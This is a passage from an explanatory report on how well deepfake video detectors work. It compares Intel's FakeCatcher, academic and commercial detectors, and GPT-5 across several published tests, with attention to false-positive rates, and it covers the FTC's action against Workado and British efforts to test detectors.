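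A pulse is also most likely to survive in studio footage. In fakes from the older FaceForensics++ collection, the correlation with the driver's heart rate ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. Earlier researchers may well have been right about many of the compressed, low-quality fakes they studied.

The BBC's clips showed two white men, so they could not test whether the method works equally well on darker skin. The Berlin participants had varied ethnic backgrounds, and the researchers used a colour calculation designed to work regardless of skin tone. However, they did not report results by skin tone, and twelve people would be too few for a reliable comparison. Their study therefore neither confirms nor refutes Intel's claim that its own tests found no significant difference.

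### Tests on videos from social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) collects material flagged as possibly AI-made during 2024 by users of X and of TrueMedia.org, a free detection site run by a nonprofit. The video part contains 1,072 real videos and 964 fakes. Seven people labelled the material by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation, and they discarded anything they could not classify.

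The researchers tested three open-source video detectors, whose average AUC fell from 0.93 on the datasets in their original publications to 0.55 in this test. This is a drop of about 41%, although the paper's abstract gives 50%. The best of them, GenConViT, fell from 0.96 to 0.63, and the other two were no better than guessing. Each detector labelled 31% to 39% of the real videos as fake and missed at least half of the fakes. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025) reports a similar AUC for GenConViT, 0.62, on a small subset of the same videos.

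Commercial detectors did better. Chandra and colleagues tested six video models from companies that had not seen the material, but their contracts prevented them from saying which product got which score. Intel was not among the companies. The best model labelled 78% of the videos correctly, with an AUC of 0.79. It caught 77% of the fakes, and 77% of the videos it flagged were fake. These figures imply that it flagged about 21% of the real videos.

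These videos were unusually hard, because people often uploaded them when they couldn't tell whether they were real. The same detector would probably do better on ordinary uploads. The comparison with human analysts is also somewhat unfair to the software. Chandra and colleagues estimate that analysts are at least 90% accurate, but they base this on how often the head of the labelling team agreed with the other labellers, who could all have made the same mistake. The analysts could also search the web for the original video, while the detectors had only the file.

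GenConViT improved considerably after retraining on 60% of the collection. It labelled 75% of the remaining videos correctly, and its false-positive rate fell from 31% to 17%. Much of the commercial detectors' advantage may therefore come from better training data. Commercial detectors were also stronger on audio and images. The best audio detector was 89% accurate. The best image detector was 82% accurate, and 99% of the images it flagged as fake were fake.

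Lin, Lin and colleagues ran a test closer to the BBC's in *Fit for Purpose?* (2025). They tried three commercial detectors on 173 political videos that had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025. Their collection includes genuine material that people had wrongly called fake, where a false positive would be especially harmful.

The paper does not report false-positive rates, but they can be calculated because its other figures correspond to 141 fake and 32 real videos. The table compares these results with those from the 2024 collection.

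| Videos | Detector | Fakes caught | Real videos labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by users, 2024 | GenConViT, as released | 50% | 31% |
| Flagged by users, 2024 | GenConViT, retrained | 65% | 17% |
| Flagged by users, 2024 | Best commercial detector | 77% | about 21% |
| Political, 2018–2025 | AI or Not | 83% | 59% (19 of 32) |
| Political, 2018–2025 | Hive | 34% | 9% (3 of 32) |
| Political, 2018–2025 | GPT-5 | 63% | 6% (2 of 32) |

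Like FakeCatcher in the BBC's test, AI or Not tended to label real videos fake. In Lin and colleagues' results, Hive more often labelled fake videos real, although they describe it as prone to the opposite error. The test included only 32 real videos, so the 95% confidence intervals for the share wrongly labelled fake are wide, about 41% to 76% for AI or Not and 2% to 25% for Hive.

The third product, Incode, rejected some of the videos, so its counts are less certain. Its accuracy was the highest of the three at 77%, but its AUC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Its figures most likely mean that it labelled as fake all or nearly all of the real videos it accepted. A program that called everything fake would have scored 81.5% on this collection, more than any of the three.

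Hive's accuracy was only 45%, yet it had the best AUC of the three, at 0.78. It gives a probability for each video and leaves the user to decide what counts as fake, so a lower threshold would have caught more fakes but also flagged more real videos. But a newsroom can't choose a good threshold without similar videos that it already knows are real or fake.

GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had an AUC of 0.85, higher than any of the specialised video detectors in the study. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models of this kind benefit from looking things up online. If so, GPT-5 may have identified some well-known videos by finding news coverage of them, and might do worse on a fake too new to have been covered.

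In the same study, four of the nine commercial image detectors scored below 65%, although several companies advertised accuracies above 98% or 99%. But the best image detector, from Reality Defender, reached 93.5% with an AUC of 0.96, so some products work well on real political images.

### Newer kinds of fake

Detectors that don't rely on blood flow also produce false positives. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid found in *The DeepSpeak Dataset* that GenConViT correctly labelled 98.2% of the fakes in Celeb-DF but only 56.7% of the real videos, a false-positive rate of 43%. FakeCatcher's rate on the same dataset was 24%. LipFD, a detector of lip-synced fakes, did better on real videos than on fakes, correctly labelling 97.9% of the real videos in its own test set and 69.1% of the fakes.

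Barrington and colleagues recorded 500 people on their own webcams and made more than 50 hours of deepfakes from the recordings. Four detectors that had done reasonably well on their original datasets failed on the new one. Retraining two versions of GenConViT on the new videos raised their F1 scores above 0.9 on those videos but lowered them below 0.2 on the old ones. The F1 score combines the share of fakes caught with the share of warnings that are right. A company that updates its detector therefore needs to repeat its earlier tests as well.

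By 2026, forgers no longer needed a real video to alter. In *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues used seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, to make 2,420 clips of people speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience. They generated the clips from text descriptions of 271 real videos or, for some, from a real video's first frame. Every clip lasted five seconds and had no sound.

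Nine academic detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on Celeb-DF++, a newer set of face swaps and talking faces. On the generated clips, their AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, and the detector that scored highest on Celeb-DF++ fell to 0.50. The best detector on the generated clips had an equal error rate of 36%, meaning that at the threshold where it mislabelled real and fake videos at the same rate, it got 36% of each wrong.

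Human participants also struggled, recognising 52.6% of the generated clips as fake and 76.0% of the real ones as real. They had correctly identified 74.5% of the fakes in Celeb-DF++.

Unsurprisingly, detectors trained on face swaps from 2019 fail on videos generated from scratch. Shykula and colleagues tested no commercial products, which may have had newer training data, and no blood-flow detectors. A clip generated from text might be easier for software like FakeCatcher to catch, because it has no driver video from which to inherit a particular person's pulse.

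### Who checks the claims?

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against the American company Workado over the advertised accuracy of its AI detector, which analysed text, not video. Workado claimed that the detector could tell human writing from AI writing with more than 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the underlying model was about 53% accurate in testing on non-academic AI-generated text.

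The FTC alleged that Workado's model had learned to classify only academic writing, while the company's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. FakeCatcher has a similar problem if its 96% figure comes from FaceForensics, since customers would use it on other videos. However, Intel's figure matches a published test, whereas the FTC alleged that Workado had no adequate evidence for its figure.

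Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025) dates the approval to 28 August. The order prohibits the company from advertising how well a detector works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. It also covers any image or video detectors Workado may sell. The order does not bind other companies, but it gives them some idea of what the FTC expects.

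Britain has begun official testing of deepfake detectors under a framework that ministers announced in February 2026 in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. The Home Office runs the framework with other departments and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, to evaluate detectors on realistic cases of fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. The government planned to use the results to set standards for industry, but *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, which it published two weeks later, reported no results yet. Neither announcement mentions false-positive rates. If the standards also leave them out, a detector could meet the standards while flagging far too many real videos.

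*Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) also describes an unofficial test, a collection of more than 50,000 AI-generated images, videos and audio files from Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS. Microsoft updated it in spring 2026 and allows its use only for evaluation, which should help keep it out of training data if developers follow the rule.

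Some developers now advertise more cautiously than Intel did. In October 2026, the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT announced a real-time detector for video calls that scores how likely each face is to be a deepfake. The announcement, *Deepfake-Detektor enttarnt Betrüger in Echtzeit* (2026), gives no headline accuracy figure and warns that lighting and transmission quality affect the result. Customers would therefore know when to be careful, but they would still need error rates for both real and fake faces.

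### What became of FakeCatcher?

Intel has not withdrawn the 96% claim. In September 2026, its website still carried the launch release with that figure, and the only update Intel noted there was from the day after the launch.

Demir has left Intel and now runs Cauth AI, which she founded. Her conference biography, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Speaker Bio*, repeats the 96% figure and credits her with bringing FakeCatcher to Intel. There appears to be no public record of FakeCatcher being sold, of Intel publishing an independent evaluation of it, or of Demir commenting further on the BBC's test.
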